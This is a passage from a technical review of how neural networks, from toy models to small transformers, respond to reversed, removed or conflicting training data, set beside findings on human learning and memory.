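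The researchers trained 100 networks from random starting weights at each value of *α*. The share that reversed *θ* fell as *α* grew, and the fitted curve crossed one half at *α* = 0.34 ± 0.02. Below that value most networks reversed *θ*, and above it most changed the encoder. Only 3 of the 1,800 networks did neither, and those failed the task. Networks that had to order the images by colour or by the number of shapes behaved similarly.

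When the rules were unequal, the boundary lay close to the curve *α*₁*α*₂ = 0.34² (about 0.12), with 50 networks per combination. Barak and Loewenstein took this constant from the experiments with equal rules. The shape of the boundary therefore supports the theory, but the theory did not predict its position.

A further experiment showed that the order of training also mattered. The networks learned an intermediate rule *β* between *α* and −*α*, again with 160 pairs for each rule and 50 networks per combination. They were more likely to reverse the expectation after a weak intermediate rule, and to change the representation after a strong one. This follows from the product condition. If *β* is positive, the direction of the rule changes only at the step from *β* to −*α*, so the product that matters is *βα*. With *α* = 0.6, a direct reversal gives a product of 0.36, well above 0.12, and the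 representation should flip. After an intermediate rule of 0.1, the product is 0.06, and the expectation should flip instead. If *β* is negative, the reversal comes one step earlier, but the same product determines the outcome. Two networks can therefore finish on the same data with equally good answers but have changed different parts, because one went through an extra stage.

### What a one-number expectation leaves out

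Neither route in this model counts as restructuring. When the encoder switches from encoding largeness to encoding smallness after a symmetric reversal, it reflects the images along a line and preserves the distances between them. At the encoder's output, the distortion score *R* would be 0 and CKA would be 1, although a size probe trained before the reversal would now give opposite answers. When *θ* flips instead, only the readout changes.

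The network's design rules out two other outcomes, local overwriting and keeping both versions. Because *θ* applies to every pair of images, the network cannot revise its expectation about one object without revising it for the rest, and it cannot hold a separate expectation for each setting.

A large language model has no single number that stores an expectation and no clear border between an encoder and an expectation. Many different changes to its weights could correct the same answer, and Barak and Loewenstein acknowledge that their model cannot predict which changes occur within either part. The dividing line at *α*² = 1 would not carry over either. It would move to *α*² = *k* if *θ* had a learning rate *k* times that of *w*₁, and measuring size in other units would also move it. The squared error differs from the usual loss for language models, whose gradient on the output scores stays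 bounded however wrong the answer is. The mechanism is more likely to generalise than the position of the line. If two parts of a network can each correct an error, their relative speeds affect which one changes, and those speeds depend on the inputs and on earlier training.

### When features change in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks offer a fuller account because their internal layer can hold many concepts at once. The network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) multiplies its input by one table of weights, *W*₁, to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by another, *W*₂, to get its output. A network with a single table could compute the same outputs, but the two-layer network learns differently because the update to each layer depends on the weights in the other.

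The network receives an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and has to list its properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the training data into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with a contrast among the properties, for example animals against plants with "can move" against "has roots". Its singular value *s* measures how much of the data it accounts for. Saxe and colleagues showed that if training starts from very small weights, a mode goes from a tiny strength *ε* to within *ε* of its full strength in a time of about

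(*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*),

where *τ* sets the unit of time. A mode that is twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long. Its growth follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a rapid transition. The position of an item along a contrast in the hidden layer grows with the square root of the mode's strength, so the representations separate animals from plants first and birds from fish later. In a single-layer network, all the modes develop at nearly the same time.

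Between two transitions, the network can make errors that nothing in the data supports. For example, when it has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises before falling. A wrong answer during training therefore doesn't prove that the data contains a contradiction.

This solution assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge, but a network that meets conflicting data has already learned something. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues) solved the equations for networks that start with structured weights, and *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extended the solution to a wider range of starting points.

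The main idea is visible in a network with just one weight per layer, whose output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the product *w*₂*w*₁ should equal *s*, the weights follow

d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *w*₂*w*₁)

d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *w*₂*w*₁).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so a large readout weight makes the representation change quickly, and a large input weight does the same for the readout. The difference *λ* = *w*₂² − *w*₁² stays constant during training.

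Suppose the network has learned *s* = 1 and the new data requires *s* = −1. If *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, then *λ* = 0 and the two weights stay equal. Their product is then a square, which cannot become negative, so both weights shrink towards zero and learning stalls. If *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 2 instead, *λ* is 3.75. *w*₂² cannot fall below 3.75, so *w*₂ cannot cross zero and *w*₁ must change sign. The weights end at −0.5 and 2, so the representation has flipped. If the starting values were swapped, the readout would flip instead. As in the model of Barak and Loewenstein, a quantity that training leaves unchanged determines which part changes.

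In full networks, the corresponding condition is that *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ − *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ equals *λ* times the identity matrix. Dominé and colleagues prove that reversal learning succeeds whenever *λ* is not zero. At *λ* = 0, the weights move towards a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss could still fall. Simulated networks eventually escape because of rounding errors, but only after a very long delay.

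*λ* also controls how much the features reflect the task. Near *λ* = 0, the network is in the rich regime, where its hidden representations take on the structure of the data. As *λ* moves away from 0 in either direction, the network approaches the lazy regime and learns much as a single-layer network does. With a large negative *λ*, the input weights are large and barely adapt, so most of the learning happens in the readout. With a large positive *λ*, the roles are reversed, and the small input weights still adapt to the task. Learning in the lazy regime is therefore not always confined to the readout.

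These differences affect how widely a network applies a new fact. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them that one item had a new property. Networks with *λ* at zero or above extended the property to related items, following the hierarchy, while networks with a negative *λ* and unadapted features did not. Training on a later task could overwrite earlier knowledge at any value of *λ*, even in networks with stable features.

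A network can learn a new fact without rebuilding its features if they already suit that fact. Saxe and colleagues consider a network that knows about pines and roses and then learns that a pine has some new property. They train only the readout weights for that property, which leaves the network's other knowledge unchanged. The prediction that a rose has the property is then *h*(rose)·*h*(pine) / ‖*h*(pine)‖², which depends on the same overlap between representations as the side effect in the toy case of Pluto and Neptune. The property spreads widely if it is learned early in training, when all items have similar representations, but only to close relatives of the pine if it is learned later. For an unfamiliar item with a familiar property, such as an invented "blick" that can move, they instead train the weights into the hidden layer and hold the readout fixed. Saxe and colleagues chose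 which weights to freeze in these examples, and unrestricted training might spread the change over both layers.

Neither example involves replacing an old answer. Conflicting data keeps the inputs the same but changes the required outputs, which is close to the worst case that *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* found in a linear model. Tasks with similar input features but dissimilar readouts were catastrophic for both transfer and retention, while tasks with dissimilar features but similar readouts did relatively little harm.

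Well-developed features can nevertheless make a reversal easier. Psychologists have long known that animals trained on a task well past the point of mastery adapt faster when the task is reversed. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) suggests that the extra training keeps improving the features, and that a readout learns the opposite answers more easily from good features than from random ones. This is compatible with the stalled reversal at *λ* = 0 because the explanation assumes that the features stay fixed during the reversal and only the readout learns. In the two-weight network, holding *w*₁ at 1 lets *w*₂ move smoothly from 1 to −1.

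### People facing a reversed rule

*Modeling Fluid Intelligence via Real-Time Adaptation* (Barak, 2025) includes unpublished experiments, carried out with Ron Hafzadi and Loewenstein, that test the two-pathway model on people. Participants saw rectangles that were part blue and part orange. They first learned to report the share of one colour, such as blue, which was meant to focus their attention on that colour. They then chose between two rectangles and learned from feedback that the one with more blue was correct. The rule then reversed without warning. Participants could now look for less blue, which reverses the expectation that more is better, or for more orange, which keeps that expectation but changes the representation. The colour shares of the two rectangles differed by 12% in the small-violation group and by 87% in the large-violation group.

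The first experiment, with 202 people, tested their focus by repeating the colour-reporting task once at the end. The groups did not differ significantly, and the trend was opposite to the prediction. Barak suspected that people were repeating what had worked the first time, so people in the second experiment were asked directly which colour they had focused on. In the large-violation group, 77.8% of 81 people had switched colour, compared with 65.3% of 75 in the small-violation group. The difference was modest (Cohen's *d* = 0.277, *p* = 0.0427).

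This is weak support for the model. The reported *p*-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.085. The result also depends on people's reports of their own strategy. A third experiment added intermediate rules for 327 people in four groups, but none of these groups differed significantly from the comparison groups. So the effect of an intermediate rule, which was clear in the networks, remains unconfirmed in people.

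People also had a stronger overall preference for switching colour than the networks did. When the violation was small, most networks reversed the expectation, but about two thirds of people still switched colour. Barak suggests that people find "more orange" easier to represent than "less blue", a preference the model does not include.

Barak also discusses another way people may resist an extreme contradiction. In a theory by Gershman and colleagues, a learner groups experiences by their presumed hidden causes. It adjusts what it associates with the current cause after a small error, but after a very large one it infers a new cause and learns about that separately, which protects the old memory. The learner would then keep both versions, which the two-pathway model cannot represent.

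Holton, Braun and colleagues compared people with linear networks more directly in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference during continual learning* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), giving both similar sequences of tasks. Both learned the second task faster when it was more like the first, but learning it then interfered more with the first. Some people, like networks in the rich regime, carried over more from the first task but confused the two more often. Others, like networks in the lazy regime, kept the tasks apart and transferred less.

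### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People suffer interference too, but they rarely lose a whole body of knowledge as McCloskey and Cohen's networks did. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems theory. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences as patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns that capture what experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its records, partly during sleep, so the neocortex receives new experiences mixed with older ones.

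The two systems avoid a conflict that already appears in the toy case of Pluto and Neptune. When representations don't overlap, an update to one item leaves all the others unchanged, including those that should share the new property. McClelland and his colleagues illustrated the problem with a network that had been trained on birds and fish and then had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but disrupted what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin with the earlier examples took longer but did little damage. Developers use the same principle when they replay old data during an update.

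Later experiments showed that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Rats that had learned where to find several flavours of food in an arena could learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. McClelland revised the theory in 2013 to account for this. In his simulations, a network learned new items quickly and with little interference when they fitted the structure it already had, which psychologists call a schema. When items did not fit, the network still had to learn them slowly, mixed with old examples.

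Deep linear network theory suggests a reason for the difference. The network can represent a typical new bird using contrasts it has already learned, but an item that violates them may need a new contrast, which starts weak and grows slowly. An item can be inconsistent with a schema without conflicting with earlier data. A penguin, for example, is an exception to a pattern among birds, but the network can learn about it without replacing any answer it has given before.

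### When competing memories merge or separate

Gradient learning tends to make the representations of two inputs more alike when both should lead to the same output. Experiments on human memory do not always show this effect. When people learned to predict the same face from two similar scenes, such as two barns, the hippocampal patterns for those scenes became less alike than the patterns for unrelated scenes.

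Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*, explain this with a different learning rule. When one memory becomes active, some activity spreads to its competitors. The connection between two units stays the same if their joint activity is low, weakens if it is moderate, and strengthens if it is high. A moderately active competitor therefore loses its connections to the units the memories share, and the two representations move apart. A highly active competitor gains connections to those units, and the representations merge.

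In the model, each of two similar items activates six units in a hidden layer, and the items share some of these units. Inhibition limits how many units can be active at once. It falls and rises during each trial, and a competing memory can become active while inhibition is low. Ritvo and colleagues used the model to simulate three experiments on human memory. In one, people memorised pairs of objects that differed only in colour. When the colours lay 48 degrees apart on a colour wheel, people recalled them accurately. At 24 degrees they remembered the colours as more different than they were, but at 6 degrees they no longer exaggerated the difference.

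The model reproduces the main patterns of all three experiments and makes new predictions. For instance, memories should separate early in learning or not at all, and often only one of the two representations should move. The evidence is limited because the researchers set the initial connections and adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match the results. They also deliberately left out learning from errors and regard their rule as a supplement to it.

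With conflicting data, the rule and gradient descent seem to differ in what makes representations separate. In the toy network, the side effect of an update grows steadily with the overlap between two representations. Gradient descent has no pressure to reduce that overlap unless doing so lowers the loss, for example because both items appear in the training data with different answers. In the model of Ritvo and colleagues, competition between the memories can reduce the overlap without any error signal. A brain that learns this way could protect an old memory while acquiring a similar new one.

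People and networks also respond differently to the order of training. Standard networks do best when examples of all tasks are mixed, and complementary learning systems theory holds that mixing is central to how the brain learns too. But when people learned to sort the same pictures by different rules, those who practised one rule at a time for long periods did better on a later mixed test than those who switched between rules throughout. Their errors suggested that the long blocks had helped them represent the rules separately, especially if they already tended to see the pictures in a well-structured way. Deep networks trained in the same blocks forgot the earlier rule because the representations of the two tasks interfered with each other in the deeper layers.

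## Small transformers fine-tuned after a rule is removed or replaced

The equations for linear networks do not carry over to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers can make a transformer easier to study by training a small one from scratch on an artificial language, because they then know every rule it has had to learn and can choose which ones to remove. Luo and colleagues did this with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random grammars that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

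### A language with known rules

Such a grammar starts from a root symbol and expands it, level by level, into a sequence of tokens. Each level has a rule book that lists several expansions for every symbol, and the expansions of one symbol are interchangeable, like synonyms. Chance decides which expansions a symbol gets, but no two symbols share one, so every sequence has a single correct reading. A small grammar with two levels might look like this:

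| Level | Symbol | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (root) | X | P Q | R R |
| 2 (root) | Y | Q P | P R |
| 2 (root) | Z | R Q | Q Q |
| 1 | P | a b | c a |
| 1 | Q | b b | a c |
| 1 | R | c c | b a |

The root X can expand to P Q, which can then expand to "a b b b". Writing P as "c a" instead of "a b" gives "c a b b", a different sequence with the same structure above the tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn these grammars by making their representations insensitive to such swaps. The network's concept of P is then whatever its representations of "a b" and "c a" have in common.

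The full grammar produces 24 sequences. Keeping only the first expansion of each symbol leaves three: "a b b b", "b b a b" and "c c b b". All three were grammatical before, and each still has the same root, so training on them narrows the data without contradicting any of it.

Luo and colleagues' main grammars had four levels, 24 symbols per level and sequences of 16 tokens. Each symbol had *m* expansions, where *m* was 6, 8 or 10. At *m* = 6, a grammar can generate about 11 trillion sequences. The researchers trained transformers with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token, using 128 new sequences per step, for one million steps at *m* = 6 and ten million at the larger values. They then deleted half of every symbol's expansions at every level, which left about 344 million possible sequences at *m* = 6, and trained for up to ten million more steps on sequences from the reduced grammar.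 The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules.

During pretraining, the networks learned the grammar from the bottom up, which agrees with the theory of stepwise learning in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi, 2025). From the second level on, each further level took about *m* times as many examples as the one below it.

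### Deleted rules leave the output first

Fine-tuning also worked upwards. The networks stopped using the deleted rules at the lowest level first and at the root last, and the time this took at level *ℓ* grew roughly as

*t* ∝ *m*ₖₑₑₚ^(*ℓ*/2),

where *m*ₖₑₑₚ is the number of expansions kept per symbol. With three kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below, compared with a factor of six in pretraining. Luo and colleagues think that fine-tuning is less sensitive to the level because it reuses the hierarchy that pretraining has already built.

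They trace the formula to the size of the first gradient step. If the features stay fixed and only a linear readout learns, the first step changes each token's score in proportion to the change in its probability from the old data to the new. At the lowest level with *m* = 6, a token has about six possible partners in its pair, each with probability 1/6. The deletion raises three of these probabilities to 1/3 and lowers the other three to zero. The squares of these changes sum to 1/6, which equals 1/*m*ₖₑₑₚ − 1/*m*.

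At higher levels, the context affects the next token only through a chain of rules. The prediction averages over about *m*^*ℓ* chains before the deletion and *m*ₖₑₑₚ^*ℓ* afterwards, which evens out the differences between tokens. The squared changes add up to only 1/*m*ₖₑₑₚ^*ℓ* − 1/*m*^*ℓ*. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the typical size of the change, it grows as *m*ₖₑₑₚ^(*ℓ*/2) when *m*ₖₑₑₚ is much smaller than *m*. With three of six expansions kept, level 4 takes about 5.2 times as long as level 1 under this approximation, and 3.8 times as long under the full expression.

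The argument is sound only for the lowest level, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They also fine-tuned a linearised copy of each network, whose outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, so its features cannot adapt. The copy began to drop the lowest level's deleted rules at the same time as the real network, but it lagged behind at every higher level. The fast change in behaviour therefore involves some adaptation of features as well as a new readout. Why the formula still fits all four levels is an open problem.

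### Noise erodes the representations later

The representations of the deleted rules barely changed while the output was changing. The overlap *q*ᴿ, which compares a sequence with a copy containing a deleted synonym, stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. It fell at about the same time for all three levels measured, although the network had originally learned them one after another.

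Luo and colleagues also tested what the networks could still do in the interval. In the small grammar, a fine-tuned network that reads "c a" should continue with "b b", because P Q is the only kept pair that begins with P, but it can do so only if it still recognises "c a" as P. The researchers gave their networks the first half of sequences from the full grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones, and let them write the second half. The networks usually identified the symbol behind the first half and continued it correctly, using kept rules even when the first half contained deleted ones. Much later in fine-tuning, the two halves often no longer fitted together, almost exclusively when the first half contained deleted rules.

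The proposed cause of this late decline is random drift. Each training step uses a small random batch, so its gradient contains noise. Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate *η* per step, however small the gradient is. In *t* steps, a weight travels about *ηt* if its updates all point the same way, but only about *η*√*t* if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for consistent updates and 1/*η*² for random ones. If suppression comes from consistent updates and the loss of representations from random drift, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as long and the loss of representations a hundred times as long.

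Experiments at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, matched both predictions. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided after the first rescaling, and the curves for *q*ᴿ coincided after the second. A linear probe for the symbols behind deleted expansions gave the same result as *q*ᴿ. The weights' total distance from their pretrained values also grew as √*t* in the later stage.

The decline could still have come from the continued pressure to make deleted rules ever less likely. To check this, Luo and colleagues removed a token from the loss once its score made it about 1/3,000 as likely as the top token. Use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low value, but *q*ᴿ fell exactly as before. Together, the two tests are good evidence that noise caused the decline in this setting.

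How far the weights could drift also affected when the representations disappeared. One variant pulled every weight slightly towards its pretrained value at each step. When the pull was strong enough, the probe stayed almost perfect for the whole run, but the network stopped using the deleted rules as quickly as before. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, moves them away from their pretrained values over about 1/(*ηλ*) steps, where *λ* is its strength. For *η* = 0.0001 and *λ* = 0.1, this is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time the noise needed, the representations disappeared earlier.

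In a single run, retraining on the full grammar gave more mixed results. Networks taken from the interval between the two changes relearned the deleted rules of levels 2 to 4 much faster than an untrained network learned them. They were slower at the lowest level, because they first had to undo the suppression. Networks taken after the representations had gone relearned only the root faster than an untrained network did.

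### The same order of events in English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter transformer trained on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of coherent French sentences began to resemble those of shuffled ones only after about that step.

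Two control experiments support the interpretation that the model lost its ability to use French in the second stage. Before that stage, a relevant context in French improved its predictions of an English sentence as much as a relevant context in English did, but by the end of fine-tuning the French context hardly helped. Retraining on both languages restored the model's French almost immediately if it started from step 100 of fine-tuning, but from step 1,000 onwards the model needed nearly as much retraining as one trained only on English. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French.

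The gap was much shorter here than in the grammar experiments, and the researchers varied the learning rate only in those, so it is unclear whether noise also eroded the French. A similar separation appeared only in limited cases when they fine-tuned two released coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, on a single style of indentation or string formatting.

### Earlier evidence that knowledge survives

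Earlier experiments on image networks supported the idea that outputs exaggerate forgetting. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on one set of image classes and then on another. To measure what remained, they trained a new linear probe for the first task before and after the second. In one experiment, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to about 64%, while probe accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points. In a sequence of ten tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82% to 21%, but a new probe still reached 65%.

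In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) disputed the usual reading of such results. A probe can do fairly well on a task the network has never trained on, because other tasks teach useful features too. They therefore divided the later drop in probe accuracy by the gain from training on the task. If a probe scores 60% before that training, 70% after it and 61% at the end, the drop is only nine points but amounts to 90% of the gain.

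By this measure, representations showed about as much forgetting as outputs, except on the first few tasks in a sequence. Even on those tasks, networks that had skipped a task ended with almost the same probe accuracy on it as networks that had trained on it, so most of what the probe detected could have been learned from the other tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) treats a successful probe as weak evidence on its own, and adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance returns.

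The grammar experiment largely avoids this objection. The expansions were assigned at random, so the kept rules give no evidence that "c a" stands for P. A network that still treats "c a" as P after fine-tuning must have retained this from pretraining. Luo and colleagues therefore confirm the central claim of Davari and colleagues in a case where other training data cannot explain the retention. They also limit the claim by showing that the retained knowledge eventually disappears.

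In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model already has and usually adds a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. In one experiment, they pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a network could count *a* and add one. When the learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned network restored much of its ability to count *a*.

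They found similar persistence in models that wrote short children's stories. After fine-tuning against plot twists, two of these models had a twist in 12% of their stories. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 44% in one and 56% in the other. A control model that had never trained on twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%.

The two timescales fit these results and suggest where the results stop applying. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their counting models for 10,000 steps, at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and saw larger internal changes at the higher rate. Because suppression time grows as 1/*η* and erosion time as 1/*η*², a lower learning rate lengthens the period in which the old ability survives unused. During this period, a fine-tuned model may well look as if it had only gained a wrapper around that ability. Longer training can still destroy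 the old ability, and the lag of the linearised networks indicates that even the early change is not always confined to a wrapper.

### New facts that hide old ones

Learning new facts can make old ones inaccessible in a different way. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as a person's home town, into one half for A and the other for B. They then fine-tuned the network on facts about new people, none of which contradicted the old facts. The new people's answers all came from B's half.

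Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, only the slow decline occurred.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small model in which the representations of any two facts overlap by about *α*, because all questions of one kind look alike. As in the toy case of Pluto and Neptune, an update for one fact moves the others in proportion to this overlap. At first, the updates for the new facts all push towards the same half of the answers, so they add up to a common shift that moves every old fact at a speed proportional to *α*. The facts about group A keep their positions relative to one another, but the readout now favours the wrong half.

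The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. A larger common shift therefore leaves less of that length for the part that identifies an individual person. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, this loss of detail raises the error on them, so training reverses the shift. In the transformer, subtracting the common part of the change from the output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

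The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a released language model, when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, the old facts did not recover by themselves. Removing the strongest direction from every weight update restored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that such shifts may be one form of the effect described in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), in which a model loses task alignment rather than knowledge.

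Palit and colleagues also attribute the slow decline to the new facts, rather than to random drift as in the grammar networks. In their small model, each old fact moves towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. Both explanations may be right, because the grammar networks had no new associations to learn that could move the old ones in a particular direction.

### Replacing a rule book

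None of these experiments forced a network to give up an old association for a new one. Jain and colleagues marked their pretraining tasks with separate tokens so that no input would have two different answers. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues report a test with a real conflict. They took networks trained at *m* = 6, replaced the rule book for one level with a new random one, left the other three unchanged and fine-tuned for 1.25 million steps.

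In the small grammar, a new book for the lowest level might assign "a b" to Q and "b b" to R. The old sequence "a b b b" would then stand for Q R, which no root can produce. The network has to learn that a familiar pair now stands for a different symbol, although all the higher-level rules still hold.

The networks first relied on whatever the change had left usable. Replacing the root book left the structure within each half of the sequence intact, so their loss settled near the best value that the seven preceding tokens allow. Replacing the book at level 3 left three useful tokens, and replacing the one at level 2 left a single token. When the lowest book changed, their predictions were at first little better than guessing among the 24 tokens. The networks then relearned the hierarchy in stages, much more slowly than they had made the first adjustment, and they had more levels to relearn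 when the changed book was lower.

Luo and colleagues tracked the network's representations by replacing a symbol with a different one from the new grammar and measuring how similar the final-layer representation remained. High similarity means the representation hardly depends on the symbol. Similarity rose towards 1 at the symbols directly below the new book and at the levels above them, then fell again as the network learned the new associations. Lower levels changed less, and only temporarily.

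This looks like a collapse of the upper hierarchy followed by restructuring, but Luo and colleagues warn that the probe does not show that the old representations are completely lost. It uses only sequences from the new grammar, so it measures how well the network has adapted to the new associations. The earlier layers might still represent "a b" as P even if the last layer no longer uses the result. Probing every layer with sequences from the old grammar would test this. So would retraining the network on the old rule book and comparing how fast it and an untrained network learn.

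## Training on data that contradicts itself

In the experiments described so far, a network learned one version of a fact and then another. Large text collections usually contain both versions, and developers shuffle the documents, so neither version comes first. A network trained on such a collection might store a mixture weighted by how often each version occurs, or only the more common one. Or it might keep both and choose between them using a cue in the text, such as its source, style or date.

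### What the loss favours

Suppose that 70 documents call Pluto a dwarf planet, 30 call it a planet, and the documents do not differ in any other way. If a network gives "dwarf planet" the probability *p* and "planet" the rest, its average loss is

*L* = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.7, where the loss is about 0.61. Raising *p* to 0.99 would increase the loss to 1.39, because the network would give a probability of only 0.01 to the answer in the 30 documents that disagree. The loss is therefore lower for the mixture than for the majority version. This difference may not show in the outputs, because a model set to produce its most probable answer gives "dwarf planet" every time in either case.

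If a document's date always reveals which answer the document gives, the network can bring the loss to zero by tying each answer to its date. A less reliable cue only shifts the probabilities of the answers. Suppose that 63 of the 70 "dwarf planet" documents have a recent date, but so do 3 of the other 30. The best probability for "dwarf planet" is then 63/66, or 95%, after a recent date and 7/34, or 21%, after an older one.

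This calculation doesn't determine how the model answers a question without a date, because every training document had a date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term intra-memory conflict for contradictions that a model learns from its training data, and measures them by how much the model's answers vary in meaning. High variation could mean that the model learned a plain mixture of the conflicting claims, or that it learned two separate versions and the question lacks the cue that selects between them.

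### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether a network's probabilities settle at the frequencies in its training data. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a network that reproduced the frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

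The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose a problem allows 12 different errors and the network has not memorised which one appeared in its training data. If it gives the correct solution 50% of the probability and divides the rest evenly among the errors, each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead measured the correct solution's share of the total probability of all the solutions, right or wrong, that the generator could have produced.

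When the errors were random, the correct solutions' share was 59.0% in a network with 86 million weights, although the network preferred them in 87.4% of single comparisons. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% among problems whose solutions had equal length. The network therefore did not favour correct solutions over consistently false ones, and its preference depended on how often each appeared in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rules, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

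Larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, gave similar results on problems outside their training data. The correct share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against consistent ones. Memorisation cannot explain an even split on new problems, so these networks had probably learned both the correct and the false rules. Krestnikov studied only their outputs, which do not show whether the two sets of rules share representations.

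Random errors may be weak because a correct method carries over from problem to problem, whereas the network has to memorise each random error separately. Krestnikov had argued for a stronger version of this explanation, in which networks prefer whichever system has the shorter description, but withdrew it after false rules with more stored constants did no worse than those with fewer. The predictability of errors had a clearer effect. When a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the correct share in the larger networks fell to 43–45%. Even then, the correct solution remained more probable than the error the digit selected, and the fall may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct method. Not every consistent error matched the correct solution, which kept a 55.6% share against a rule that only added a constant to the first multiplication.

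### Source and style as cues

Real-world documents that give conflicting answers nearly always differ in other ways too. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models group writers with shared features into personas and use these groups to separate true statements from false ones. A source's name need not be meaningful for a model to group documents by source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers put each document's web address before its text. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

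*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the style of a text affects which of two conflicting claims a language model favours. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two biographies that differed in birthplace, university and other details. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on five texts of each version, with one version always in one style and the other always in a different style. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to short, plain statements of the two versions. The newspaper version was more probable than the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and a correctly spelled version was more probable than a badly spelled one in 59.5%. Between newspapers and scientific reports, neither had an advantage over the other.

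Even when test sentences were written like a novel, the model favoured the newspaper version in 64.8% of cases. This counts against the idea that the model simply tied each version to its style, although a short test sentence may be too weak a cue. In another experiment, where the texts did not conflict, the model learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles than from the others. Style may therefore have affected how well the model learned each version, rather than acting as a cue for recalling it later.

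To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues created new ones using biographies attributed to invented newspapers. For one group of biography subjects, they varied how often neutral texts supported each newspaper's version. For a second group, the model saw only one biography from each newspaper, so neither version was more frequent. When the newspapers had equal support in the first group, the model showed almost no preference between them in the second. When support was unequal, it preferred the newspaper that had agreed with the majority. A model can thus learn to prefer a source that agrees with the majority on some facts, and apply that preference to facts for which there is no majority.

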